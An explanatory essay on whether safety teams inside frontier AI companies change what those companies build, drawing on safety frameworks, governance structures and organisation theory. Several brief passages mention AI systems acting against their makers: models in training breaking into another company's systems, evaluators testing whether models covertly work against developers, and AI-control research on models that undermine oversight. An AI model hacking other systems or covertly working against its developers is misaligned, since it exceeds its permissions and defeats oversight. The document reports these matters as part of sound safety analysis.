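# Can Safety Work Inside AI Companies Change Their Direction?

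## What internal safety work is and what would count as changing direction

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by behaving in ways their makers did not intend. Much of it happens inside frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a handful of others. Internal safety work is the research, testing, policy and security work that a company's own employees do on the risks of AI.

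Companies that employ safety staff also compete to build stronger systems quickly. Their safety staff might slow or redirect that competition, or they might leave it unchanged and make it easier for everyone else to accept. To tell which is happening, we need to define a company's direction, meaning what it builds, how fast, with what resources and for what ends. Making a product safer doesn't necessarily change that direction, because a company can fix every fault its safety staff report and still train the next model on the planned date and at the planned size.

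### What safety staff do

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists four kinds of safety role: technical research, work on AI governance, the design of company rules for releasing systems, and information security. Some technical researchers work on alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend. Security staff guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy.

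Other staff test for dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to measure the most a determined attacker could get out of it. Their biological weapons tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to the release of the agent. The company runs automated tests first. If those leave doubt, it can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or probing by outside experts.

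Safeguards are measures that keep a capability from doing harm once testers have found it. Engineers train the model to refuse certain tasks, build monitors that flag suspicious use, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. In a February report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write usage policies, watch how models behave after launch, and pass what they learn back to the researchers.

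Internal safety jobs can be senior. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $550,000 a year plus equity. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the duties included setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needs more safeguards or a restricted release. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI later disputed a Financial Times report that it had dissolved its Preparedness team. The company said that by August 2026 it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all under its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

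### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year, and according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic apparently influenced them. Meta has since published a Frontier AI Framework.

OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks show how a threshold works. A model counts as "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit large-scale hacking, for instance by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without help. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before it releases the model. The next threshold is "Critical", which OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes as the ability to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems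 and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release, and it committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

So the High threshold applies to releases, and the Critical threshold extends to training. In both cases someone has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the framework allows "holistic judgment" in addition to test scores.

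### Who decides, and three powers a safety team may hold

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes every final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. Before that, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reads one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The group may recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones. It commits to keeping its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without consulting them. The board may reverse a decision.

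Advice, a required sign-off and a veto are different kinds of power. Leaders can reject advice. They must obtain a required sign-off before they go ahead, but the signatory may work for them, and they may be able to rewrite the rule that requires it. They cannot override a veto.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise on releases, though it has the final say on smaller matters, such as whether the framework covers a doubtful case. At Anthropic, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, must approve any decision that relies partly on a marginal risk argument, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. This is the argument that going ahead adds little risk because other companies already sell comparable systems. The board and the Trust are overseers, not safety staff. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible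 Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also promised to let employees report suspected breaches anonymously to a Responsible Scaling Officer.

Training runs used to get less attention than releases. That changed at OpenAI in 2026, after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model in training seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams can therefore stop a single activity, but the system doesn't give anyone a say over whether the company should train the model at all.

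The rules on that larger matter are still forming. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI left open whose approval is needed for what looks like a required sign-off, writing only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's chain of command is also not a guide to Google DeepMind or Meta, where AI development is one part of a much larger corporation.

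### Two answers

Reform from within is the view that safety-minded employees can change an AI developer's direction. The best case for it starts with how few people can build the most advanced models. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade reports one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world know how. The number has grown since, but a company may not survive losing such people, so it has to listen to them. Staff also see faults before anyone else and can act faster than a legislature. 80,000 Hours adds that they work with stronger models and more computing power than outsiders can get. A few employees can also change the industry if their company's safety policy prompts rivals to write their own.

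The scarcity argument is weaker for safety staff, because the people a company most needs to keep are those who make its models more capable. Safety staff share that leverage only when those colleagues side with them. The Brookings commentary also concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, because leaders control the budgets.

The opposing answer is that safety work mainly brings legitimation, making a company's existing course more acceptable to staff, customers, lawmakers or the public without changing it. The strongest form of this argument doesn't assume bad faith. Safety research is part of the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to control models, and it arguably sped up the whole field by making them useful. Safeguards also make release possible, since OpenAI's framework allows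 a model rated High to be released once its safeguards are good enough. On this account, the company builds what it would have built anyway, at nearly the same speed, and meets less resistance because conscientious people work there. Organisation theorists call parts of this pattern decoupling, a gap between formal policy and daily practice, and co-optation, the absorption of critics. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a related charge when he sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court had ruled on the allegation when ITPro reported it.

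Both answers can be true of the same team. Suppose engineers build a filter that reliably blocks requests for help with growing dangerous viruses. Fewer people can misuse the model, but the company can also now sell a model it would otherwise have had to hold back, and spend the income on training a stronger one.

### Five levels of change

Arguments about influence often go wrong because one side is thinking of a small change and the other of a large one. A five-level scale makes clear how large a change each side means.

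1. **A fix to a model.** Engineers train it to refuse help with weapons, and it goes on sale on the planned day.
2. **The timing or terms of a release.** In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. It had earlier withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.
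3. **Staff and computing power.** OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being watched. For every 100 units spent on running them, that is about 20 more for checking on them.
4. **What is trained and how fast.** That same month OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).
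5. **The company's goals, ownership or business model.** An imaginary case would be a developer that gave up building more capable systems and lived by selling security tools for existing ones.

The levels rank how deep a change goes, which can differ from how much it costs. For example, a month's delay to a flagship product may cost more than a new safety team. The levels also don't specify who caused the change.

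### The test of influence

Internal safety work changed a company's direction if it caused the company to make a sacrifice that outside pressure, commercial interest or leaders' earlier plans do not explain. The sacrifice matters because acts that require little of a company are equally consistent with safety work having changed its direction or not. A company that only wanted to look careful would readily publish a set of principles, but it would be more reluctant to leave expensive chips idle.

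Outside pressure covers laws, lawsuits, bad press and demands from governments. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document showing how its safety practices line up with a California statute on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). If a statute already requires a practice, the safety team can claim little credit for it. OpenAI also says some of its internal practices go beyond current law, and those are a better place to look for the influence of staff.

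Commercial interest is harder to separate from the influence of safety staff, because customers want models that follow instructions and no company wants its weights stolen. A chief executive may also have intended to be cautious before any safety team offered an opinion. But that earlier plan may have come from safety staff who drafted a rule years before it took effect, in which case a researcher has to look for their influence at the time leaders adopted the rule.

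Several of these explanations could apply to OpenAI's slowdown of August 2026. OpenAI gave two reasons for it: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be a Critical model. The incident was public and embarrassing, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that four other services had been hacked as well, so OpenAI had customers to reassure. It also had a rule from April 2025 that required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. The dates help a little in separating these causes. OpenAI stopped some of its research workloads immediately after the incident, which points to the incident as the cause. It added a further monitoring requirement for Astra after concluding on 7 August that the model might be Critical, so the work of its own testers is the more likely trigger for that step.

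### An invented example: a release delayed by six weeks

A hypothetical company plans to launch a model on 1 March and expects it to earn $10 million a week. (The example is unrelated to Anthropic's six-week training delay.) On 10 February, its testers report that the model gives usable help with growing a dangerous virus. The company launches on 12 April with a new filter and announces that it took the extra time for safety. The safety team appears to have delayed the release by six weeks at a cost of $60 million in expected revenue, which would be a level 2 change.

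The announcement left out two other causes of the six-week delay. The chips that the company needed to serve customers did not arrive until 29 March, so it could not have launched before then, and this commercial constraint accounts for four of the weeks. A regulator had also asked the company to wait for government tests, which ended on 5 April, and that accounts for a fifth. Earlier plans do not explain any of the delay, because the schedule that the chief executive approved in December had the launch on 1 March with no time in reserve. That leaves one week and $10 million attributable to the safety team.

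This test is strict and can understate the testers' influence, because it counts only the part of the delay that nothing else would have produced. Their finding was enough by itself to produce the whole delay, since the filter would have taken until 12 April even if the chips had come early. If the regulator wrote its letter because the testers had shared their results, the fifth week counts as their influence after all. Nothing changed at level 4 if the company kept training its next model throughout.

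To work any of this out, a reader would need the launch schedule from before the finding, the dated test results, the team's recommendation, the delivery dates for the chips, the letters from the regulator and some record of the chief executive's reasons for the decision. It would also help to know how often leaders had turned down similar recommendations, since a company may announce the one delay it accepted without mentioning those it rejected.

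Nearly all of these records stay inside the company. OpenAI documents its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. It gives the public an account of the tests and reasons behind a major release, but may shorten or redact that account to protect safety or its intellectual property. Former employees know more, but until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, according to 80,000 Hours. Outsiders often have only a company's word. InfoCom reports that Anthropic said it decided on its six-week training delay independently of any safety incident. If that is true, it rules out one rival explanation but not the others.

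Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could narrow the gap. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, including Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. Thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reprints Apollo's terms and argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Apollo's assignment is to find out whether the models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them, not whose advice the chief executive followed.

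## What organisation theory predicts about reformers inside companies

Outsiders rarely see the records that would show who caused a decision at an AI company, but organisation theory can help them work out beforehand what reform and legitimation would each look like. Sociologists and management researchers have studied reformers and compliance offices in public agencies, schools and personnel departments since the 1940s. Hardly any of the classic work concerns AI, and some of it rests on a single case. It does describe, step by step, how organisations absorb, ignore or give way to insiders who want something different.

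### Absorbing critics

The idea of co-optation comes from Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in the American South. Selznick defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability. In formal co-optation, the newcomers get titles, seats and public responsibility, but the existing leaders keep control of decisions. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives real influence over decisions to a group powerful enough to harm it, usually without announcing it.

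An AI company practising formal co-optation would hire well-known critics, give them a team and a committee, and leave release decisions with the chief executive. Outside criticism would then drop, because several of the people best placed to make it would have joined the company and signed its confidentiality agreements. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the company wants expertise and the critics want to help.

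In Selznick's own case, the group brought inside changed the organisation, which people who accuse safety teams of being co-opted tend to forget. The authority ran much of its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau, a powerful farm lobby. Those allies gave the authority political protection, and its agricultural staff came to share their positions and even resisted public ownership of land around the reservoirs. In a talk for the book's fiftieth anniversary, reprinted in *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and Lancaster, 2015), Selznick warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's goals.

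If Selznick was right, safety staff will get real power only when their group could damage the company from outside. If the wider AI safety field depends on AI companies for salaries, models and computing power, it is in the same position as the authority, and its goals may drift towards those of the companies. Historians still argue over Selznick's case. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis, traces the authority's early development to New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination".

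### Departments that outsiders expect to find

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, ask why modern organisations have elaborate formal structures when researchers kept finding that daily work departed from them. They argue that laws, professions and public opinion settle what a proper organisation ought to have, such as a personnel department. Organisations adopt these parts because doing so brings trust, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not it improves their work, and because going without them looks negligent. Safety is one of their examples. Companies came to need safety rules, departments and programmes, and No Smoking signs protected companies from charges of negligence "regardless of their enforcement".

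The parts an organisation adopts can get in the way of its work. A general rule may not fit the case at hand, and following it costs money. The organisation could refuse the rule, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that its structure doesn't match its work, or promise to reform. Meyer and Rowan find a flaw in each of these responses. For instance, an organisation that refuses the rule gives up outside support, and one that promises reform concedes that its present arrangements are inadequate.

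The stable solution is decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the department on its chart, lets the work follow practical needs, and avoids checking whether the two match. Managers delegate to professionals and leave them alone. They also record activity and play down results, so hospitals count patients treated rather than patients cured. Boards and accrediting agencies accept this because trust is easier to maintain than inspection.

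The theory implies that every large AI developer will have a safety team, with similar titles and published policies, but that what these teams can do will vary widely. It also predicts that companies will report how many tests they ran and say little about how often a result changed a plan. The staff can be wholly sincere. Meyer and Rowan describe the good faith in such organisations as "in no way fraudulent", and they think committed people work hard backstage to keep things running smoothly, which helps the gap between policy and practice persist. Interviewers have since reported this decoupling among ethics staff at technology companies.

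Decoupling should be weaker where outsiders can judge the output. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers can inspect a car and discredit it, but that a high-school graduate is harder to discredit. Similarly, users can test a filter against dangerous requests by trying to get past it, but a claim that a model won't deceive its developers is harder for outsiders to check. The same safety department might therefore have a lot of control over fixes to a model (level 1 on the five-level scale) and almost none over what the company trains next (level 4). This whole argument rests on illustrations rather than a test, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether loosely coupled organisations serve society worse.

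### Courts that accept a company's own procedures

Lauren Edelman's work on symbolic compliance describes the same process in the courts, where there is statistical evidence for it. American law banned discrimination at work in 1964 without specifying what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues argue in *When organizations rule* that these structures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and eventually among judges. They call this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law regulates end up shaping what it means.

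*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, by Krieger, Best and Edelman, examined a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first thirty-five years after the 1964 act. Some judges inferred from the presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining them. Employers were much more likely to win those cases. This doesn't prove that the judges' deference decided the cases, because employers with good procedures may discriminate less, and judges who already favour the employer may cite its procedures to justify their decision.

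Safety frameworks could go the same way. Developers wrote them before most legislators had acted, and OpenAI has already matched its practices to the requirements of a California statute and a European code. If a court hearing a case about harm from a model considers only whether the developer had a framework and a safety team, the team will help the developer's defence just by existing. A written warning from the team that leaders ignored would undermine that defence, so company lawyers would have a reason to prefer that staff raise concerns aloud rather than in writing.

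### Objecting and leaving

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) offers more hope to reformers. Members of a failing organisation can leave ("exit") or stay and object ("voice"). When members leave, managers learn that something is wrong but not what. Managers can learn more from objections, but objecting takes time and uses up goodwill, and managers can ignore it. They have more reason to listen when they believe the speaker may otherwise leave. Loyalty helps by delaying exit long enough for voice to work, but someone who would never leave cannot use the threat of leaving to gain influence.

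A small model makes the conditions exact. Suppose a company gains 1 by dropping a safeguard. A researcher loses *c* by objecting and gains 1 if the company restores the safeguard. Her continued work is worth *L* to the company. *E* is how much better off she would be elsewhere than at the company without the safeguard.

- If *E* is below zero, she stays even when the company ignores her. The company keeps both its gain and its employee, worth 1 + *L*, so it always ignores her.
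- If *E* is above zero, she leaves when ignored. The company then compares *L*, from restoring the safeguard and keeping her, with 1, from ignoring her and losing her. It gives way only if *L* is greater than 1.
- She bothers to object only if winning, worth 1 − *c*, beats leaving at once, worth *E*.

Voice therefore works when *L* > 1 and 0 < *E* < 1 − *c*. She needs an alternative, but not one so attractive that she leaves without arguing. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) reformulated and extended Hirschman's framework as a general model for politics.

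As an invented example, if a safeguard costs the company $10 million and a researcher costs $2 million to replace, one researcher's objections will not change the decision. Replacing six researchers who would leave together costs $12 million, so the company should adopt the safeguard. The model overstates their leverage in one respect, because it treats the dispute as a single event. A company that expects more objections later may accept a $12 million loss now to discourage them.

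Hirschman also saw that exit can ruin voice. Parents who care most about teaching may be the first to move their children from a declining public school to a private one, and the school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it. In a safety team, the researchers most worried about the company's course may likewise be the first to leave, even if leaders don't push anyone out. Those who remain then agree more with management on average, later objections are weaker, and more people conclude that objecting is pointless.

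Reformers who stay risk being ignored. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War and remained in their posts. Colleagues came to expect their objections, and would listen but discount them. Hirschman still thought there was some value in having doubters inside when a crisis came, since leaving an organisation that can harm everyone gives no protection from what it does. A safety researcher could make that argument honestly for years or use it to excuse never acting, and the theory gives no way to tell which she is doing.

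### Staying and pushing

*Crossroads Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (Meyerson and Scully, 1995) studies people who live with this problem throughout their careers. These tempered radicals are committed both to their organisation and to a cause at odds with its dominant culture. CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism* (2026) presents this position as an alternative to exit, surrender and assimilation. Meyerson (2004) describes insiders who often succeed in their jobs and whose tactics range from very quiet to strident. She calls one of the quiet tactics "disruptive self-expression", which means acting on personal values in ways that make colleagues question habits they had taken for granted.

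Reformers gain influence slowly through this mechanism. Someone earns credibility by doing her ordinary job well, then uses some of it to make a small change within her own discretion. The change becomes normal practice and colleagues who liked it become allies, which gives her next request a better chance. A safety researcher working this way might get an extra test added to one launch and find it on the standard checklist a year later. Outsiders would see gradual improvement at levels 1 and 2 of the scale that isn't credited to anyone. It is much less clear whether enough small wins ever add up to a change in what a company trains, or why.

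Meyerson and Scully drew on interviews, conversations, personal reflections and archival reports. These are good evidence of how such people act and what they lose by it, but poor evidence of how often they succeed, because the people who failed and left are harder to find. Such people are also hard to recognise. Until a large issue arises, a researcher who concedes small points to save her credibility for it looks just like one who has stopped caring.

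Public promises may help a reformer. Corporate social responsibility (CSR) refers to companies' commitments to social and environmental aims. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argue that gaps between CSR talk and action, which critics usually treat as a fault, can stimulate improvement. Once leaders have announced an aim, employees can quote it in budget requests, journalists can ask about it, and leaders may come to see themselves as people who hold it. Meyer and Rowan regarded a promise of reform as awkward for leaders because it makes the present look inadequate, but an employee can use that awkwardness to support a budget request.

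Talk can also discourage employees. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* considers a company whose talk about its aims mainly persuades the company itself. Employees compare the rhetoric with what they see, and they disengage if leaders simply keep repeating it. A better outcome requires open argument about what the aim means in particular situations. Both papers are conceptual, so they show how talk might lead to action but not how often it does. They suggest that a vaguely worded safety framework could still work if staff are allowed to argue openly about what it requires of the next model.

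The clearest example of an organisation beginning to enforce an old commitment comes from a school. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the sociologist Tim Hallett described his fieldwork in an urban elementary school that was officially committed to accountability while its teachers worked largely as they liked. A new principal began to enforce the commitment by watching classrooms and holding teachers to the rules. Hallett called this recoupling, the tightening of a loose link between policy and practice. In the turmoil that followed, teachers lost their sense of how to do their jobs, and many turned against her.

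So a framework that begins as ceremony can later bind the company. OpenAI's 2025 rule on Critical models, which first mattered for a real model in August 2026, may be an example, though the Hugging Face attack is a rival explanation. Hallett's case supports reform from within less than it first appears to, because reformers at the bottom did not bring about the change. The principal had authority over the teachers, and the wider school system already demanded accountability. Similarly, a safety team may write the rule, but someone with power has to decide to use it.

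### Where the theories disagree

The theories disagree most about whether it matters that safety staff are hard to replace. In Hirschman's account, it matters a lot, because a company has little to fear from losing people it can easily replace. In Meyer and Rowan's account, the company needs the department more than the individuals in it, and any qualified successor will keep up appearances. Both accounts can hold for different staff at the same company. An engineer can bargain if nobody else understands her monitoring system, but a policy document may be just as useful to the company after the person who wrote it leaves. A well-known researcher may have leverage even if others could do her work, because a public resignation damages the trust that the department was there to create. That leverage probably shrinks each time a company survives such a resignation without losing customers or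 other staff.

The theories imply that whether visibility helps reformers depends on what outsiders can see. Publishing a framework, an organisation chart and a list of tests shows them the formal structure, which in Edelman's account may strengthen its value as a symbol without changing practice. Decoupling becomes harder to sustain when outsiders can see practice, such as which recommendations leaders rejected and whether a required test finished before the launch. Aspirational talk also needs practice to be visible, since nobody can hold a company to its words without knowing what it did. Somebody must also want to look, and Meyer and Rowan expect that boards and agencies will often prefer not to. Research on regulated industries suggests that self-regulation works better when a regulator is watching.

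Reformers can also gain influence by controlling something the company needs. Selznick's farm lobby had political support. A safety team might control a required sign-off, a monitoring system that training cannot run without, or the techniques that make a model useful to customers. A team with none of these has only its arguments, and a tempered radical would have to win each point through personal standing. But the most valuable things a safety team can control tend to be things the company would want anyway, so its successes there will often fail the test of influence. To pass the test, the team has to use the standing it has gained when safety conflicts with revenue.

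### Signs that would separate the predictions

More safety staff and longer frameworks fit either answer, so the useful observations are those for which legitimation and reform lead to different expectations.

| What to look at | Expected if the work mainly legitimates | Expected if insiders change direction |
|---|---|---|
| Costly recommendations | Leaders accept cheap ones and reject or postpone expensive ones | Leaders accept some expensive ones, including when no outsider is watching |
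| A rule about to bind | The company softens or reinterprets it shortly before it would apply | The company follows it, with visible internal conflict |
| Threats to resign | Leaders replace the staff, and plans stay the same | Concessions come before people leave |
| After critics leave | Objections become rarer and milder | Successors keep the same powers and go on using them |
| Requests to inspect | The company offers policies and counts of tests | The company opens its decision records, including rejected advice |
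| Lawsuits and inquiries | It cites the existence of a team and a framework | It shows that the procedures changed particular decisions |

A single row can mislead. Leaders may rightly reject an expensive recommendation because the finding behind it was weak, and a company may soften a rule because its testers learned that the old threshold measured the wrong thing. The order of events helps distinguish such cases from decoupling. Decoupling is a poor explanation if the safety team asked for the softer rule before anyone knew which model it would affect, but a good one if product managers asked for it in the week that a model failed the test.

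Quiet concessions are the hardest to find. When a threat to leave works, nobody resigns, and outsiders see an uneventful launch with an extra safeguard that the company may describe as its own idea. Resignations are much easier to count, but many happen after voice has already failed. A list of cases built from public departures will therefore understate insiders' influence, while one built from company announcements will overstate it.

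## The arguments for and against doing safety work inside an AI company

People offered a safety job at an AI company have to accept or refuse it before anyone knows how much such jobs achieve. They have debated the choice publicly for years, often on the forums of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The case for taking such a job rests on four claims: companies will build frontier systems whether or not careful people help; some safety work can only be done inside these companies; a committed person will achieve more there than whoever would otherwise get the job; and the good that person does will outweigh any help they give to the AI race.

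80,000 Hours accepts enough of the case for inside work to recommend some safety roles, but its overall verdict is "it's complicated". It tells readers to avoid most other jobs at these companies, including fundraising and making models more powerful, unless they have great trust in the leadership. It also says that the hope of influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. Its case for the safety roles therefore rests on the work itself, and it treats any change in the company's direction as a bonus.

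### Someone will build it anyway

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company's founders thought refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. They looked for a middle way, in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals have to compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that when many organisations can build powerful AI, the danger depends a great deal on how each of them trains and tests it.

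The blog Astral Codex Ten asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. The post admits that the dates are made up, but they illustrate a real worry about rivals. A campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to the companies most responsive to public pressure, and developers who care less would take the lead.

The same post also contains the best evidence against the premise. People who believed that someone would build AI anyway kept founding companies to build it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, was an early advocate of AI safety. OpenAI's founders warned of the damage AI could do, and their company probably started a race with DeepMind. Safety researchers then left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

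Critics who regard AI developers as ordinary profit-seeking corporations also argue that even a careful company has to behave much like the others. Frontier models cost so much that a company can stay in the lead only if investors expect large returns, and investors won't fund a model that its maker might refuse to release. 80,000 Hours partly agrees and expects commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike. One can hold this view and still approve of technical safety jobs, since a profit-seeking company also wants a reliable product, even if it resists rules that would hold the product back.

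Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude, thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he compares the present industry with an imagined one without Anthropic, and feels worse about the second. He also thinks the company's overall effect doesn't settle whether he should work there, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does net harm.

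Another reply to the premise is that governments could stop everyone at once. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, points out that countries have already agreed to treaties against the spread of weapons. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a pause would be harder to agree on than any of those treaties, because AI is also a hugely valuable economic technology. Amodei takes a position between theirs in his September essay. He no longer thinks competition on safety is enough, and asks companies and then countries to slow down together. Donald Trump refused, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

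The premise is hard to dispute if it means only that somebody will build these systems. It is much weaker as a claim about when they will be built, and most of the argument is about timing. Amodei's request makes sense only if the pace of development can change.

### Work that needs inside access

Some safety research needs a frontier model before its public release, or more computing power than outsiders can afford. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by a researcher about to join a frontier company's safety team, gives the example of testing a new model against a safety framework, which requires access to that model. Access also helps researchers build "model organisms", models that demonstrate a particular danger, so that they can try out remedies. Insiders can also get their results used more easily. Outsiders must get the right engineers to read their work,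 believe it and act on it, while an insider has managers whose job includes persuading those engineers.

But outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research test frontier models too, and they can tell the public that a company was wrong to release one. Outsiders also supply many safety ideas. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers, began at Redwood Research, and companies later adopted it.

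Buck Shlegeris of Redwood nevertheless wants people inside to receive such ideas. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a company in a great hurry whose leaders pay lip service to AI risk, and ten employees who seriously fear that its models will act against it. The ten have little influence, and the company keeps them because firing them would be more trouble. Their work must therefore use little computing power, perhaps 3% of the company's total, and must not slow down their colleagues. Within those limits they can collect evidence of danger, install safeguards and do some alignment research. Outside researchers can help by designing techniques that a team this small could install.

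Commenters thought this too generous. Ten people among about 1,000 researchers are 1% of the staff, but one commenter guessed that a team doing work the company undervalues would get more like 0.3% of the computing power. He thought the team could still do something useful with that. His larger objection was that almost every useful safety measure disturbs other people's work. He made an exception for monitoring that checks, after the fact, what models have been doing inside the company.

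Shlegeris's scenario is persuasive because it assumes very little. The ten insiders fix models and install monitors (level 1 on the five-level scale), but they never convince anyone to slow down and cannot change the company's course. Inside access can therefore justify taking a job at the company even if reform from within fails completely, provided that a small team can install something that works.

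Insiders might also warn the public when a company is about to do something dangerous. Opponents of taking these jobs reply that companies will share the most worrying information only with senior staff. They add that an employee can usually raise the alarm only once, so she may wait for clearer evidence until it is too late.

### The person who would otherwise have the job

People use replaceability, the idea that someone else would do the job anyway, both to excuse taking a harmful job and to argue that a good one is less worth taking.

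80,000 Hours finds it a weak excuse that somebody else would do the job anyway. Companies don't choose perfectly, but an offer is some evidence that the person will do the work better than the next candidate, and so do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra person probably means extra work done. 80,000 Hours adds that most people think it wrong to do harm merely because somebody else was going to. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues that the market for safety jobs is different, because far more people want them than the companies can hire and the next candidate may be nearly as good.

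A hypothetical example shows why the number of jobs matters. Ana would do work worth 10 at the company and 6 at an outside institute. Ben, the runner-up, would do work worth 8 at the company and 5 at the institute.

- If there is one post and Ana takes it, the total is 10 + 5 = 15. If she declines, it is 6 + 8 = 14, so her choice adds 1.
- If the company would hire both of them, Ben goes in whatever she does, and her choice adds 10 − 6 = 4.

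A commenter asked Elmore what would happen if safety-minded employees left in large numbers and less worried people replaced them. She answered that "almost nothing would change at the labs" and that the movement outside would gain force and clarity. Another commenter asked why the companies then pay these employees so much. A third suggested that the employees might be helping to build profitable products without making the company any more careful. High pay shows that a company values someone's work, but it may value that work for reasons other than safety.

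Carlsmith worries that if too many safety researchers work at Anthropic, they may come to think alike and become unwilling to criticise it, and other places may have too few of them. He accepts that he makes this worse by joining.

### Drifting towards the company's view

Elmore's main objection is that working at an AI company changes the employee. She argues that one person can't redirect a company of 1,000 people with investors to satisfy. In 2016 she favoured putting safety people into OpenAI, while it was small enough for them to shape its culture. She thinks ChatGPT's success ended that chance.

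This drift could have several ordinary causes. Employees spend their days with colleagues who are on average more optimistic about AI, and their views move towards those of their colleagues. Their shares gain value when the company does well. 80,000 Hours also describes "golden handcuffs", where pay is so good and rewards staying so much that people leave later than they think they should. It doubts that many will reverse their views completely, since the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously.

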